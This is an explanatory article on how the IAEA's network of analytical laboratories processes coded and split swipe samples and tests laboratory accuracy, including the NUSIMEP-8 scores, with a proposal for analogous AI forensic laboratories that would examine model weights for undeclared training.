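# The IAEA Network of Analytical Laboratories and blind split samples as a model for AI forensic laboratories

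## What does the IAEA's laboratory network do, and what would an AI forensic laboratory do?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), based in Vienna, checks that states use nuclear material only as they have declared. As part of this work, inspectors wipe dust from surfaces in nuclear plants, and the agency distributes the samples among its own laboratory at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, and laboratories in its member states. These laboratories form the Network of Analytical Laboratories (NWAL). The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), a yearly report to member states, lists 26 qualified laboratories at the European Commission and in 13 countries, including the United States, Russia and China.

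Since 1996, laboratories in the IAEA's network have routinely analysed dust collected by inspectors. A network of AI forensic laboratories has only been proposed. Its laboratories, located in several countries, would examine the finished files of AI models to find out whether anyone had carried out undeclared large-scale training.

### Declared material and undeclared activity

Safeguards are the technical measures the IAEA uses to verify that states keep the promises in their safeguards agreements. By mid-2025, 191 states had such an agreement in force. Most are comprehensive agreements, which cover all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires this kind of agreement of states without nuclear weapons.

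A state with a comprehensive agreement declares what it has, and the IAEA checks whether the declaration is correct and complete. To check that it is correct, inspectors count and weigh the declared material, take small samples of it, and compare the results with the operator's books. If someone has removed uranium from a declared store, the results should not match the books. These checks can't show whether the state has undeclared material elsewhere. Dust samples are used mainly to look for that. In 2023 the IAEA collected 565 samples of nuclear material and 600 environmental samples, most of them cloths of the kind described below.

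Before the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA did not verify that declarations were complete, according to *Environmental Monitoring for Nuclear Safeguards* (1995), a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. The agency assumed that national intelligence services would find any secret programme. Its inspectors did not normally have access even to a building next door to one they visited regularly. Iraq put prototype plants for weapons material on the same sites as its safeguarded civilian plants, and inspections before the war missed them.

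The IAEA's safeguards glossary uses "undeclared" for material or activities that a state had a duty to declare but did not. A laboratory can find traces of a process, but whether that process broke a rule depends on what the state had agreed to report.

### What a swipe picks up

A swipe sample is a ten-centimetre square of cotton cloth that an inspector rubs over a surface. According to Wagman, in *Detecting Nuclear Material Smaller Than a Pin*, it picks up millions of tiny dust particles. The method works because plants that handle uranium or plutonium cannot contain all of it. Filters reduce the releases but do not stop them, and people, equipment and air currents carry particles into corridors and adjoining rooms. In *Swipe check* (Dixit, 2016), Stephan Vogt, then head of the IAEA's environmental laboratory, compares this to a kitchen, where a speck of something always remains however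 often someone cleans. The laboratory's instruments can detect less than a trillionth of a gram of uranium or plutonium.

Inspectors can also collect soil, water or leaves, but these usually come from farther away, where the traces are more dilute. Swipes are small, and the cotton contains very little uranium of its own. An inspector can also take several swipes from the same spot, so that more than one laboratory can later analyze material from it.

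Analysts mostly look for an isotope ratio in the dust. Isotopes are atoms of the same element with different numbers of neutrons. Every uranium atom has 92 protons, but uranium-235 has 143 neutrons and uranium-238 has 146. An isotope ratio is the number of atoms of one isotope divided by the number of atoms of another in the same material. In uranium from the ground, about 0.7 percent of the atoms are uranium-235 and nearly all the rest are uranium-238, a ratio of roughly 1 to 140.

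Only uranium-235 of these two isotopes can sustain a chain reaction, so both reactor builders and bomb builders want uranium that contains a higher share of it. Raising that share is called enrichment. Fuel for ordinary power reactors contains 3 to 5 percent uranium-235. The Office of Technology Assessment puts the minimum for a nuclear explosion at 20 percent, though it says an effective weapon needs far more. The ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 is 1 to 24 at 4 percent enrichment and 9 to 1 at 90 percent.

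The ratio is good evidence of enrichment because little else changes it much, apart from time in a reactor. The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so milling, dissolving, burning or corroding uranium hardly affects the ratio. Enrichment also leaves behind depleted uranium, which has less uranium-235 than natural uranium. Commercial plants discharge it at about 0.3 percent uranium-235. A grain well above or below the natural 0.7 percent therefore points to enrichment somewhere, though not necessarily in the building where the inspector found it.

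Dust can also contain plutonium, which is man-made in any significant quantity. Plutonium slowly produces americium-241 as it decays, so an analyst can work out from the amount of americium in a grain when someone last purified the plutonium.

### Bulk analysis and particle analysis

In bulk analysis, a laboratory dissolves the whole swipe. Chemists add a known amount of a separated isotope as a tracer, extract the uranium and plutonium, and measure them in a mass spectrometer, an instrument that sorts atoms by mass. This gives the total quantity of each element on the swipe and its average isotopic composition. According to Wagman, one sample takes three to four weeks on average.

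In particle analysis, the laboratory lifts particles off the cloth, some only a micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre) across, and measures them individually. In one common method, an ion beam knocks atoms out of the particles, and the instrument forms one image from uranium-235 and another from uranium-238. Each bright spot is a particle, and comparing its brightness in the two images gives its enrichment. *Key Tools for Nuclear Inspections*, a 2002 IAEA Bulletin article by David Donohue, then head of the IAEA's clean laboratory, describes automated runs that cover up to several thousand uranium particles. The main source of uncertainty is the small number of uranium-235 atoms that a single particle yields. The random error in a count is roughly its square root, so a count of 100 atoms has a random error of about 10 percent.

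A hypothetical swipe shows why the difference matters. Suppose it holds 1,000 uranium grains of equal size, of which 999 are natural and one is weapons material enriched to 90 percent. Dissolved together, they average 0.79 percent uranium-235. A good mass spectrometer can distinguish that from the roughly 0.7 percent in natural uranium, so the bulk laboratory would detect that enriched uranium was present. But 973 natural grains and 27 grains of reactor fuel at 4 percent also average 0.79 percent, and a fuel plant may legitimately hold that material. The laboratory can tell the two cases apart only by measuring individual grains, and only if it finds the one grain of weapons material.

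Sources disagree about which method is more sensitive. The Office of Technology Assessment says particle analysis is, while the IAEA's *How Environmental Sampling Helps Verify the Peaceful Use of Nuclear* says bulk analysis is. They seem to mean different things by "sensitive". Particle analysis is better at finding a single unusual particle among many, and bulk analysis is better at detecting a minute total amount spread through the dust. In 1995 particle analysis was the more expensive method, and laboratories reserved it for cases that needed it. The IAEA now orders it for every swipe, often with bulk analysis in parallel at a separate laboratory. Because the two laboratories then use different methods, a fault in one method has no particular reason to appear in the other.

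### From Iraq to routine use

The IAEA first used these techniques in earnest in Iraq in 1991. The ceasefire that ended the Gulf War gave inspectors access to every suspected nuclear site, but by the time they arrived, Iraq had removed or hidden much of the equipment and prepared cover stories for the rest. Inspectors had little left to count, so they took smears from machines and walls and collected soil, plants and water. Their first eight inspections produced 464 of these and similar samples.

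The analyses found uranium that matched nothing Iraq had declared. Some of it was so depleted that no commercial process could have made it. This pointed to electromagnetic separation, an old technique that uses so much electricity that experts were slow to believe anyone would still use it. After three inspections, Iraqi officials admitted to the programme. The Office of Technology Assessment credits "other means" as well as sample analysis, and the most extreme reading, 0.06 percent uranium-235, came from a recovered piece of separation equipment rather than from dust. Sample analysis can also mislead inspectors. A scientist from a US national laboratory apparently carried particles from his own workplace to several Iraqi sites, where inspectors unknowingly collected them.

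In 1993 the IAEA began Programme 93+2 to make safeguards able to test whether declarations were complete. Field trials of environmental sampling in cooperating states were a central part of the programme. In Australia, inspectors swiped a building that had housed a small enrichment project, closed and dismantled 14 years earlier. The cloths still carried enriched uranium, as well as uranium more depleted than the declared levels. The sampling had revealed an activity that the inspectors did not know about, and it took further enquiry to learn that it was harmless. Early tests had fed the centrifuge with uranium that was already depleted.

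The IAEA's Board of Governors approved the method, and routine use began in 1996, mostly in enrichment plants and in buildings with hot cells, the shielded rooms where operators handle highly radioactive material. In *The IAEA Environmental Sampling Programme*, Cooley, Kuhn and Donohue report some 700 sampling points in more than 45 such facilities by June 1997. They write that a first round of swipes gives each facility a baseline, a record of the material its past work has left behind. Laboratories measure later swipes but do not rule on whether a state has cheated. They send their results to the IAEA's Department of Safeguards, which compares them with the baseline and the state's declaration. If something does not fit, the department can order a new measurement, take new samples or ask the operator to explain.

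### What an AI laboratory would examine

A finished AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is mostly a very large file of numbers called weights, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. The weights usually start as random values. During training, the model predicts each next token (a short piece of text, often part of a word) in a huge body of text, and a computer adjusts the weights after each batch of predictions to reduce the errors. The developer can then copy the file, sell it, publish it or keep it secret.

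Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic this takes. For a model that uses all its weights on every token, engineers estimate it with a simple rule:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of operations, N the number of weights and D the number of tokens in training. The six is the approximate number of operations per weight for each token: one multiplication and one addition to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the weight. A model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training needs about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. That scale is one reason why proposals to limit or monitor AI development so often use compute as their measure. Compute is also easier to define than ability and harder to hide than an idea, though it is a rough proxy for what a model can do, since better methods get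 more ability from the same number of operations.

Weight forensics means inferring how a model was made from its finished weights. An AI forensic laboratory would mainly check whether a model's weights fit its stated history or suggest large training runs that nobody declared. For example, a company might say that it gave a published model a little extra training. If the laboratory found that the two models' weights were unrelated, the company's account would be wrong, and its model may have needed a thousand times more compute than it reported. Similarly, a state might declare a short training run when the weights look like the product of a much longer one.

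A nuclear laboratory measures enrichment, which is nearly the same quantity the IAEA wants to know. An AI examiner can't read training compute directly from a model file. The examiner can count the weights, N, but not the training tokens, D. A model with 8 billion weights might have trained on 160 billion tokens or on 15 trillion. The compute differs by a factor of more than 90, yet the two files can be the same size. Any evidence of the difference has to come from subtler traces in the values of the weights. The examiner also has no natural baseline like the one for uranium, which is 0.7 percent uranium-235 in the ground almost everywhere.

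An AI laboratory would also get its evidence differently. Uranium dust escapes even when the operator doesn't want it to, so wiping a surface with a cloth can expose a process the operator meant to hide. Model weights don't escape this way. The laboratory could test only models that a developer had published or handed over, or that someone had leaked or seized, and not a secret model that stayed on its owner's machines. Even a clear finding would need a rule to be judged against, and no international agreement yet obliges states to declare their training runs to an inspectorate.

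### Coded, split and blind control samples

The IAEA guards against bad laboratory work in several ways, three of which are easy to confuse. In an analogous case, a food inspector suspects that a shop dilutes its honey with sugar syrup and buys a jar.

She soaks off the label and writes a number on the glass. The jar is now a coded sample. The laboratory cannot see whose honey it is, which makes it harder to favour a friend or punish a rival, but coding does not prevent careless work.

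She then pours half into a second jar and sends the two halves, called a split sample, to different laboratories, which report to her separately. If one laboratory makes a mistake or invents its result, the reports will probably disagree, but she can't tell from the disagreement alone which one to believe. If both laboratories use the same faulty test, they may agree on a wrong result.

So she prepares another jar at home with exactly one part syrup to four parts honey, numbers it like the rest and sends it along. This jar is a blind control sample, because she knows what is in it and the laboratory does not know it is being tested. She can also send a jar of honey she knows to be pure, which analysts call a blank, to catch a laboratory that finds syrup where there is none.

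The IAEA renumbers its swipe samples so that laboratories cannot see which country or facility they came from. It assigns at least two laboratories to the detailed analysis of each sample, and includes clean cloths and cloths with known additions among the real ones. An AI network could try to do the same with model files. It would remove the developer's name and include some reference models whose training history the examiner knows but the laboratories do not. It would also send several laboratories copies of the same weights, which would be exactly identical, unlike any two swipes.

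## How does a swipe reach several laboratories without revealing where it came from?

Before each inspection, staff at the IAEA's clean laboratory in Seibersdorf pack unused cloths into sampling kits. They work in filtered air because a grain of uranium that settled on a cloth would later look like one from the inspected plant. The laboratory produces about 1,000 kits a year, according to the IAEA handbook *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011). A kit also holds clean-room gloves, zip-lock bags, labels, a pen, a data form and a roll of aluminium foil, which the inspector lays out as a clean working surface.

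Each kit becomes one sample, so a sample usually contains several cloths. *Environmental Sampling for IAEA Safeguards* (Kuhn, Fischer and Ryjinski, 2001) describes a standard kit of seven cloths, each in its own bag, with an IAEA identification number already on the label. Dixit gives a range of six to ten cloths. At seven cloths each, the 600 environmental samples of 2023 would contain more than 4,000 cloths.

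### At the plant

Inspectors first wipe their own clothing. This pre-inspection check should reveal any particles left from an earlier visit, so that analysts can allow for them when they interpret the real swipes. *Life cycle of a sample* (Wagman, 2022) shows the cloths for this check as part of the kit. A similar check might have detected the particles that the American scientist apparently carried to sites in Iraq.

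Inspectors open the sealed kit only at the place they mean to sample. They work in pairs so that one can handle the dirty cloths and the other the equipment, which limits contamination. In the first years of the programme they took many samples, each from a single spot. By 2001 they mostly took composite samples, using the cloths of one kit to wipe a larger area, which left the laboratories with fewer samples to analyse.

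Hot cells need a different sampling kit because nobody can reach into them by hand. Operators use remote manipulators to wipe surfaces with small pieces of cellulose, which travel in plastic bottles inside lead shielding.

Each used cloth goes into its own bag, and all the bags go into a larger one with the paperwork. Inspectors carry the sealed package to Seibersdorf or send it by secure transport. The cloths' origin is not hidden yet, because the inspectors know the country, the building and the surface they wiped, and the number on the kit links the cloths to that place.

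### The new number

The sample gets a new number at Seibersdorf. In 1997, according to Cooley and colleagues, the Department of Safeguards assigned these numbers. Wagman wrote in 2022 that the IAEA laboratories assign them when samples arrive. These may be the same people, since the office that runs the laboratories is now part of the department. Somebody has to keep a list matching old numbers to new ones so that the IAEA can connect each result with a building. Neither Cooley and colleagues nor Wagman says who can see that list.

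The IAEA gives two reasons for coding swipes. The 2011 handbook cites confidentiality, because dust can reveal what a plant has processed, and states and companies do not want foreign laboratories to know whose dust they are analysing. Wagman cites independence. Coding also keeps laboratories from spotting the blind control samples that the IAEA mixes in with real swipes, which would be easy if the real swipes carried place names.

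In a leaflet on its laboratories, the IAEA writes that its own analysts also receive samples in anonymous containers, with a bar code and a list of the measurements to make. That passage seems to concern the laboratory for declared nuclear material, but Dixit writes that the relabelling applies to all swipe samples.

### Screening in the bag

Staff screen the sample with two instruments before anyone opens a bag. Screening shows how radioactive the cloth is, which determines how the IAEA may ship it and who may handle it. It also helps analysts decide which detailed measurements to request.

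Many radioactive isotopes emit gamma rays at energies that help identify them. In gamma spectrometry, a germanium detector behind ten centimetres of lead counts each sample for an hour and records how many rays arrive at each energy. Caesium-137 and ruthenium-106, for example, form when uranium atoms split, so finding them suggests that the sample contains material that has been in a reactor. Analysts care more about each isotope's ratio to caesium-137 than about its amount. Because the isotopes decay at different speeds, the ratios help show how long ago the fuel left the reactor.

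In X-ray fluorescence, a robot arm holds the bagged cloth in an X-ray beam for four to five hours. Each element on the cloth emits its own characteristic X-rays, which the instrument uses to map where the uranium lies. It can detect about 35 nanograms (billionths of a gram) of uranium per square centimetre. Venchiarutti, Stadelmann and colleagues (2021), who developed reference particles used to test laboratories, put the typical load of natural uranium at 2 to 3 nanograms on an entire swipe. X-ray screening would miss that amount even if all of it lay within one square centimetre. Yet at the handbook's figure of ten billion uranium atoms in a grain one micrometre across, that amount equals the uranium in several hundred such grains. The method picks out heavily loaded cloths, which could contaminate a clean laboratory, but it cannot show that a cloth is free of uranium.

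The clean laboratory is not licensed for samples that are too radioactive for normal shipment. When inspectors already know a sample is that radioactive, it goes instead to the IAEA's nuclear material laboratory, also at Seibersdorf, for screening and storage.

### Who gets which cloth

The screening results go to the IAEA's information analysts, who choose the laboratories and tell them what to measure. The choice depends partly on what the IAEA wants to learn about the facility, so at least some of the analysts have to know where the sample came from. Kuhn and Fischer, in *Environmental Sampling Information*, describe the analysts' database, which combines data from inspections, facilities and laboratories and produces the letters of instruction sent to the laboratories. Each laboratory receives coded cloths and a list of measurements.

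The IAEA has published less about how it divides a sample than about how it hides the sample's origin. In the IAEA Bulletin, Donohue gives three reasons for having a network: some methods are too expensive for the IAEA to set up itself, its own laboratories need help at busy times, and several laboratories can make parallel measurements on "replicate subsamples", meaning matching swipes from the same place. He does not say how often they do so. The 2011 handbook describes subsamples going to network laboratories after screening but gives no number. The figure of at least two laboratories comes from Wagman's 2022 article, the most definite of these accounts.

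Wagman's magazine article, written for general readers, does not rule out exceptions or specify whether the two laboratories make the same kind of measurement. If one measures particles and the other dissolves its cloth, neither has repeated the other's work.

Wagman's figures for 2021 also raise doubt about whether every sample goes to two laboratories. Outside laboratories analysed about 80 percent of that year's samples, and Seibersdorf analysed the rest. If every sample had gone to two laboratories, sometimes including Seibersdorf, the shares should add up to more than 100 percent. Either the figures are for cloths or analyses rather than whole samples, or some samples went to Seibersdorf alone. The IAEA now seems to normally use more than one laboratory per sample, but it is unclear how often two of them make the same measurement on matching swipes.

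The IAEA can divide a sample by sending whole cloths to different laboratories, without cutting any of them. In a hypothetical allocation of a seven-cloth kit, it could send one cloth to a bulk laboratory in one country and one each to particle laboratories in two other countries, and keep the remaining four. Separate cloths are useful because bulk analysis destroys the cloth. The laboratory burns it at 600 °C for four hours and dissolves the ash in acid.

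Each additional laboratory that examines a sample has less time for others, and capacity is already scarce. Balsley, Humphrey and Baude (2024), in *The IAEA Network of Analytical Laboratories (NWAL) and the Need to Expand*, report that the number of environmental samples has doubled in a decade, from about 300 to 600 a year, while the network has hardly grown. At two laboratories per sample, 600 samples mean at least 1,200 assignments. Seibersdorf can handle no more than a fifth of the samples, and a sample now takes on average a month longer to process than in 2019. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) lists more capacity for these samples among the 17 needs for which the agency most wants outside support.

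### Why honest laboratories can report different particles

Two swipes from the same wall carry different dust. The first cloth removes much of the loose dust, so a second cloth on the same spot picks up what is left. In a composite sample, the cloths may have touched different parts of the room. Every cloth will pick up plenty of a material that covers the whole wall, so these differences matter mainly when a material is present only as a few grains, as undeclared material may well be.

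Suppose a wall holds 5 grains of highly enriched uranium. An inspector picks up all of them on 6 cloths, and each grain is equally likely to end up on any cloth, regardless of where the others go. The chance that one grain misses a given cloth is 5/6. The chance that all five miss it is

(5/6)⁵ = 3,125 / 7,776 ≈ 0.40

A laboratory that receives one of these cloths therefore has a 40 percent chance of finding nothing, however good its instruments are.

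If the IAEA sends two of the six cloths to two laboratories, one to each, the chance that both cloths are free of these grains is (4/6)⁵, or about 13 percent. The chance that both carry at least one grain is about 33 percent. In the remaining 54 percent of cases, only one cloth carries any, so two laboratories that make no mistakes would contradict each other more often than not.

In practice, a laboratory may be more likely to miss the grains. Grains can stick together, and if all five formed one clump, a given cloth would have an 83 percent chance of carrying none. A laboratory may also overlook grains that are on its cloth, because an automated run covers only several square millimetres of the material under the instrument. If it finds each grain on its cloth half the time, its chance of reporting none rises from 40 to 65 percent.

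With 50 grains instead of 5, the chance that a given cloth carries none falls to about 1 in 9,000. If one laboratory then reported many enriched grains and the other reported none, chance would be a poor explanation, and the IAEA would have reason to suspect a mistake or contamination. But nobody knows in advance how many grains were on the wall, so the evaluator has to estimate the number from the same swipes that gave conflicting results.

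Two laboratories can also get different bulk results without either making a mistake. If two cloths each hold 2.5 nanograms of natural uranium, and one also holds a single one-micrometre grain enriched to 90 percent, the average on that cloth rises from about 0.7 to about 0.85 percent uranium-235. According to the 2011 handbook, bulk isotope measurements are accurate to within 1 to 5 percent of the value, so a competent laboratory would notice the change. A laboratory testing the other cloth would correctly report natural uranium.

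### From measurement to conclusion

The laboratories enter their results in a secure database. A network laboratory can report that it found grains of uranium enriched to 60 percent, but it can't judge whether this is suspicious because it doesn't know what kind of plant the swipe came from. Such grains may be ordinary dust in a plant that makes fuel for research reactors, but alarming in one that has declared only fuel for power stations.

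Headquarters matches each coded result to the sample's origin. According to Kuhn and colleagues, analysts in the Department of Safeguards can view the results of a sampling campaign alongside the facility and the location of each sample, or search by country, type of facility or laboratory. They use cluster analysis to group grains of similar composition, and compare the findings with what fuel-cycle models predict a plant's declared work should have left behind. For the first round of samples from a facility, they discuss a written evaluation with the state and may revise it if the state supplies new information.

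A State Evaluation Group of inspectors, analysts and other specialists draws the conclusion, and a swipe result is one piece of the information it considers. According to the IAEA safeguards glossary, the agency evaluates a state using all the relevant information it has, including the state's own declarations, inspection results, open sources and information from third parties.

For most samples, one institution measures and another draws the conclusion. Samples that the IAEA measures at Seibersdorf are an exception, because the analysts and the evaluators both work for the Department of Safeguards. For these samples, the separation depends on the code and on the department's internal rules.

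### When results do not fit

When a result does not fit a state's declaration, the IAEA can order a new measurement. According to Donohue, this may be a re-check by the same laboratory or an analysis of archived material. Neither he nor Cooley and colleagues give a rule, such as a referee laboratory or a majority vote, for when two laboratories contradict each other. The IAEA could presumably use the same steps, including new samples, but their value depends on why the laboratories disagree.

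If the same laboratory rechecks its work, it can catch a mistake in a calculation or a misread spectrum, but it is less likely to catch an error built into its method. A different laboratory can analyze an archived cloth, and because inspectors took that cloth on the same day as the others, the plant had no time to clean up in between. But the archived cloth carries its own random share of the grains. In the example with five grains, it too has a 40 percent chance of carrying none, so a negative result from it would not prove the first laboratory wrong. With new samples, the building may also have changed since the first visit.

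Bulk laboratories can repeat a measurement much more closely than they could with a second cloth. After dissolving the ash of a cloth, they keep part of the solution before adding tracers and measuring the rest. Dissolved uranium spreads evenly through the liquid, so if a measurement of the stored solution gives a different result, uneven dust can't be the cause. However, any uranium that got in while the laboratory was burning or dissolving the cloth will also be in the stored solution, so measuring it again can't reveal that contamination.

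The IAEA also archives screened samples, but neither the handbook nor Donohue states how many cloths it keeps or for how long.

An evaluator who dismisses a single odd grain as an error may be discarding the only trace of an undeclared process. The IAEA's glossary warns more generally, in an entry on statistics, that discarding outliers without a clear explanation can lead analysts to underestimate how much a population varies. But an odd grain may also be contamination, and Donohue advises evaluators to look out for that, as well as for mistakes and for interferences, in which the instrument misidentifies one substance as another.

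### What a code cannot hide

Giving a swipe a new number hides the name of the country but doesn't change the composition of the dust. Analysts study that composition to work out what the starting material was and how and when it was processed. Their findings sometimes also suggest where. A laboratory that received Iraq's extremely depleted uranium under a code in 1991, while inspectors were searching the country, could easily have guessed its origin.

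Less exotic samples can also provide clues to their origin. Venchiarutti and colleagues write that the particles on a swipe often reflect the full range of uranium that a facility has processed. A facility can therefore have a recognisable mixture, which a laboratory might remember after many years of analysing swipes, or which its staff might know from other work if the plant is in their own country. A piece of cellulose in a plastic bottle very probably came from a hot cell. A request to determine the age of plutonium suggests that the IAEA expects to find plutonium.

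Laboratories probably can't identify the origin of many samples, and none of this shows that they do identify any. Natural uranium and ordinary reactor fuel are found in many countries, so a laboratory can learn little from a cloth carrying only these about where an inspector wiped it. More unusual material could have come from fewer places, and a laboratory with a government to protect would also have the most reason to guess its origin. The IAEA could disguise the composition only by mixing other uranium into the dust, which would spoil the evidence.

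## How does a laboratory qualify, and how is its accuracy checked?

The IAEA admits a laboratory to the network for a specific type of analysis, and a member that wants to offer another type has to qualify again. Savannah River National Laboratory (2023), a US government laboratory, names five areas: environmental samples, nuclear material, material characterisation, heavy water, and reference materials and quality control. For environmental samples, the IAEA keeps separate lists for particle analysis and bulk analysis. In 2022 the particle list had ten laboratories and the bulk list had eleven, with only four on both, according to the IAEA's *D&IS Programme for Nuclear Verification 2022–2023*.

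Savannah River joined the network in 2016, when it qualified to measure plutonium isotopes in nuclear material. It had to qualify again for each method of measuring how much uranium or plutonium a sample contains. *NWAL Validation report for U Assay by Potentiometric Titration* (Morales-Arteaga and Thomas, 2022) describes the final test. In November 2018 the laboratory received a uranium fuel pellet and three vials of dried uranium and plutonium nitrate as part of the IAEA's Nuclear Material Round Robin. This comparison between laboratories also included other network members, candidates and the laboratories of nuclear plants.

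The chemists dissolved the pellet and measured its uranium content in two ways. In titration, they added a reagent of known strength until it had reacted with all the uranium. In isotope dilution, they added uranium-233 as a tracer and used a mass spectrometer, as in the bulk analysis of a swipe. Two technicians prepared the samples on different days, which would help expose a mistake by either of them. Titration gave 88.17 percent uranium by weight and isotope dilution gave 88.07 percent. The IAEA judged both these results and those for the nitrate satisfactory.

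The IAEA's evaluation is from July 2019, but the laboratory didn't write its validation report until March 2022. It gained the new qualifications that year, more than three years after the samples arrived, even though it was already a member of the network. Balsley and colleagues say a new laboratory usually takes two to five years to qualify.

### How accurate must a laboratory be?

A laboratory reports each result with a standard uncertainty, which is the typical size of the error. It usually doubles this figure to get the expanded uncertainty, and the true value should fall within that margin of the result about 95 percent of the time. Analysts write the multiplier as k, so a doubled uncertainty has k = 2. The IAEA expresses its measurement quality goals as expanded uncertainties, given as percentages of the measured value.

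*NUSIMEP-8* (Jakopič, Buják and colleagues, 2014) reports that the goal for bulk analysis of environmental samples is to measure the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 to within 1 percent. For natural uranium, that means a result between about 0.713 and 0.727 percent uranium-235. The goal is 10 percent for the rarer uranium isotopes and for most plutonium ratios.

According to *NUSIMEP-7* (Truyens, Stefaniak and colleagues, 2011), particle laboratories must also reach 1 percent for the uranium-235/238 ratio. They have to measure uranium-234 and uranium-236 whenever either isotope makes up more than one atom in a million. Below that level, they report an upper limit. Uranium-236 forms in reactors, so finding it suggests that some of the uranium has been in one.

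### The NUSIMEP-8 test

Since 1996, the European Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, has run the Nuclear Signatures Interlaboratory Measurement Evaluation Programme (NUSIMEP), which compares laboratories that measure traces of nuclear material. Its organisers publish results under code numbers, so outsiders can see how accurate the group is but not which laboratory made which error.

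For the eighth test, NUSIMEP-8, staff dissolved mixed oxide fuel, which contains both uranium and plutonium, and added natural uranium. The Joint Research Centre also used this solution in *REIMEP-17*, a parallel test for nuclear-material laboratories, which had its own accuracy limits. For NUSIMEP-8, staff diluted the solution about 20 million times, until each gram contained 10 nanograms of uranium and 0.11 nanograms of plutonium. They filled 70 ampoules with about ten millilitres each and sent one to every participant.

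The IAEA formally recommended that network members take part, but the test was also open to other laboratories. Of the 25 laboratories that registered, 19 reported results, and ten of those belonged to the network. The laboratories knew they were taking a test but did not know the isotope ratios. Fifteen of the 19 said they had treated the sample by their routine procedure.

### z-scores and zeta-scores

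The organisers gave most results two scores. In the formulas below, x is the laboratory's result and r is the reference value. The allowed standard deviation, σ, is half the IAEA's quality goal, and u(x) and u(r) are the standard uncertainties of x and r.

z = (x − r) / σ

zeta = (x − r) / √(u(x)² + u(r)²)

The z-score measures whether the result is accurate enough for the IAEA's purpose. The zeta-score measures whether the error is plausible given the uncertainty that the laboratory stated. For both, the organisers ignore the sign and call a score of up to 2 satisfactory, between 2 and 3 questionable, and above 3 unsatisfactory. A laboratory that states its uncertainty correctly will still get a zeta-score above 2 about once in 20 measurements by chance, and above 3 about once in 370, so one questionable score is weak evidence of a fault.

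Suppose a laboratory reports a uranium-235/238 ratio of 0.0068900 with a standard uncertainty of 0.00005. This result is invented, but the reference value is the real one from NUSIMEP-8: 0.0068092, with an expanded uncertainty of 0.0000057 (k = 2). The error is 0.0000808. The allowed standard deviation is 0.5 percent of the reference value, or 0.0000340, so

z = 0.0000808 / 0.0000340 ≈ 2.4

The standard uncertainty of the reference value is half of 0.0000057, or 0.00000285, so

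zeta = 0.0000808 / √(0.00005² + 0.00000285²) ≈ 1.6

The z-score is questionable because the error is larger than the IAEA would like, but the laboratory had reported an uncertainty large enough to cover it, so the zeta-score is satisfactory.

For each satisfactory zeta-score, the organisers also check whether the laboratory's standard uncertainty is within the IAEA's goal. Here the limit is 0.5 percent and the laboratory's uncertainty is 0.7 percent, so it fails. It could not have passed by claiming to be more precise, because a stated uncertainty of 0.00002 would have met the limit but raised its zeta-score to 4.0.

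A real result from one network laboratory shows why all these checks are necessary. The laboratory measured uranium-235/238 to within about 0.2 percent of the reference value, for an excellent z-score of −0.45, but it stated such a small uncertainty that its zeta-score was −3.1. When the IAEA compares results for a split sample, understating the uncertainty in this way can make two measurements of the same uranium look like measurements of different materials.

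Another network laboratory's result was off by 2.8 percent, which gave it a z-score of 5.5. It still passed on its zeta-score, which was only 0.49 because the laboratory had stated an uncertainty of 11 percent. An organiser who looked only at zeta-scores would have approved a measurement far too rough for the IAEA's purpose.

A laboratory outside the network came very close to the reference value for uranium-234/238, with near-perfect scores of 0.06 and 0.02. But the close match may have been luck, because the laboratory's stated uncertainty was 25 percent, and the limit on uncertainty was the only check the result failed.

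### What the results showed

The table gives the percentage of scored NUSIMEP-8 results that were satisfactory. The last column counts only results that passed on z-score, zeta-score and stated uncertainty.

| Isotope ratio | IAEA goal | Results scored | z-score | zeta-score | All three checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium-234/238 | 10% | 16 | 75% | 69% | 50% |
| Uranium-235/238 | 1% | 17 | 41% | 47% | 24% |
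| Uranium-236/238 | 10% | 11 | 18% | 82% | 9% |
| Plutonium-240/239 | 10% | 15 | 100% | 87% | 87% |
| Plutonium-241/239 | 10% | 11 | 82% | 64% | 45% |
| Plutonium-242/239 | 10% | 13 | 85% | 69% | 69% |

Judged by z-scores, all 15 results for plutonium-240/239 were satisfactory, but only 7 of the 17 results for uranium-235/238 (41 percent) were. Jakopič and colleagues call the uranium result "somewhat surprising" and point out that the goal for uranium was ten times stricter than the goal for plutonium. This explains much of the gap, because only 10 of the 15 plutonium results (67 percent) would have been satisfactory under the uranium goal. With so few laboratories, the remaining difference may be due to chance.

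The perfect score for plutonium also excludes two laboratories outside the network that reported only upper limits, which the organisers do not score. Both limits, 0.440 and 0.446, were wrong because the true ratio was 0.479.

Network membership made no visible difference to results for the uranium-235/238 ratio, which matters most for detecting enrichment. The published summary does not separate members from other participants, but an annex lists each laboratory's mission beside its code. Matching the codes shows that 4 of the 10 members had satisfactory z-scores for this ratio, against 3 of the 7 others. Two members and two non-members passed all three checks. Some members may have qualified only for nuclear material, where samples are far larger, but the annex does not give each one's type of qualification. All the laboratories reported that they held certification, accreditation or authorisation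 for this kind of analysis, so formal credentials did not guarantee satisfactory results either.

The members' errors on this ratio ranged from about 0.01 to 13 percent. A 13 percent error would not make reactor fuel look like weapons material, because uranium enriched to 4 percent would measure about 4.5 percent. Such an error matters more when the uranium is close to the natural level. The uranium in the test was slightly depleted, and the laboratory with the 13 percent error reported a ratio on the enriched side of natural, though its stated margin of error included the true value.

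The largest errors came from a laboratory outside the network, which reported a uranium-234/238 ratio of 1.1 when the true figure was 0.0000657. It had probably reported the ratio of the isotopes' radioactivity instead of the ratio of their atoms. The radioactivity ratio in this sample was about 1.2, because uranium-234 is far more radioactive than uranium-238. The measurement may have been reasonable, but an evaluator who received that number as an atom ratio could not have used it.

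### When the examiner makes mistakes

A laboratory's score is reliable only if the reference value is. The organisers of NUSIMEP-8 took their reference values from measurements of the concentrated solution, assuming that dilution would not change the isotope ratios. They then had to show that every ampoule held the same material (homogeneity). They tested five ampoules. The plutonium passed, but an error in the chemical separation ruined the uranium measurements, and the organisers did not have the staff or time to repeat them.

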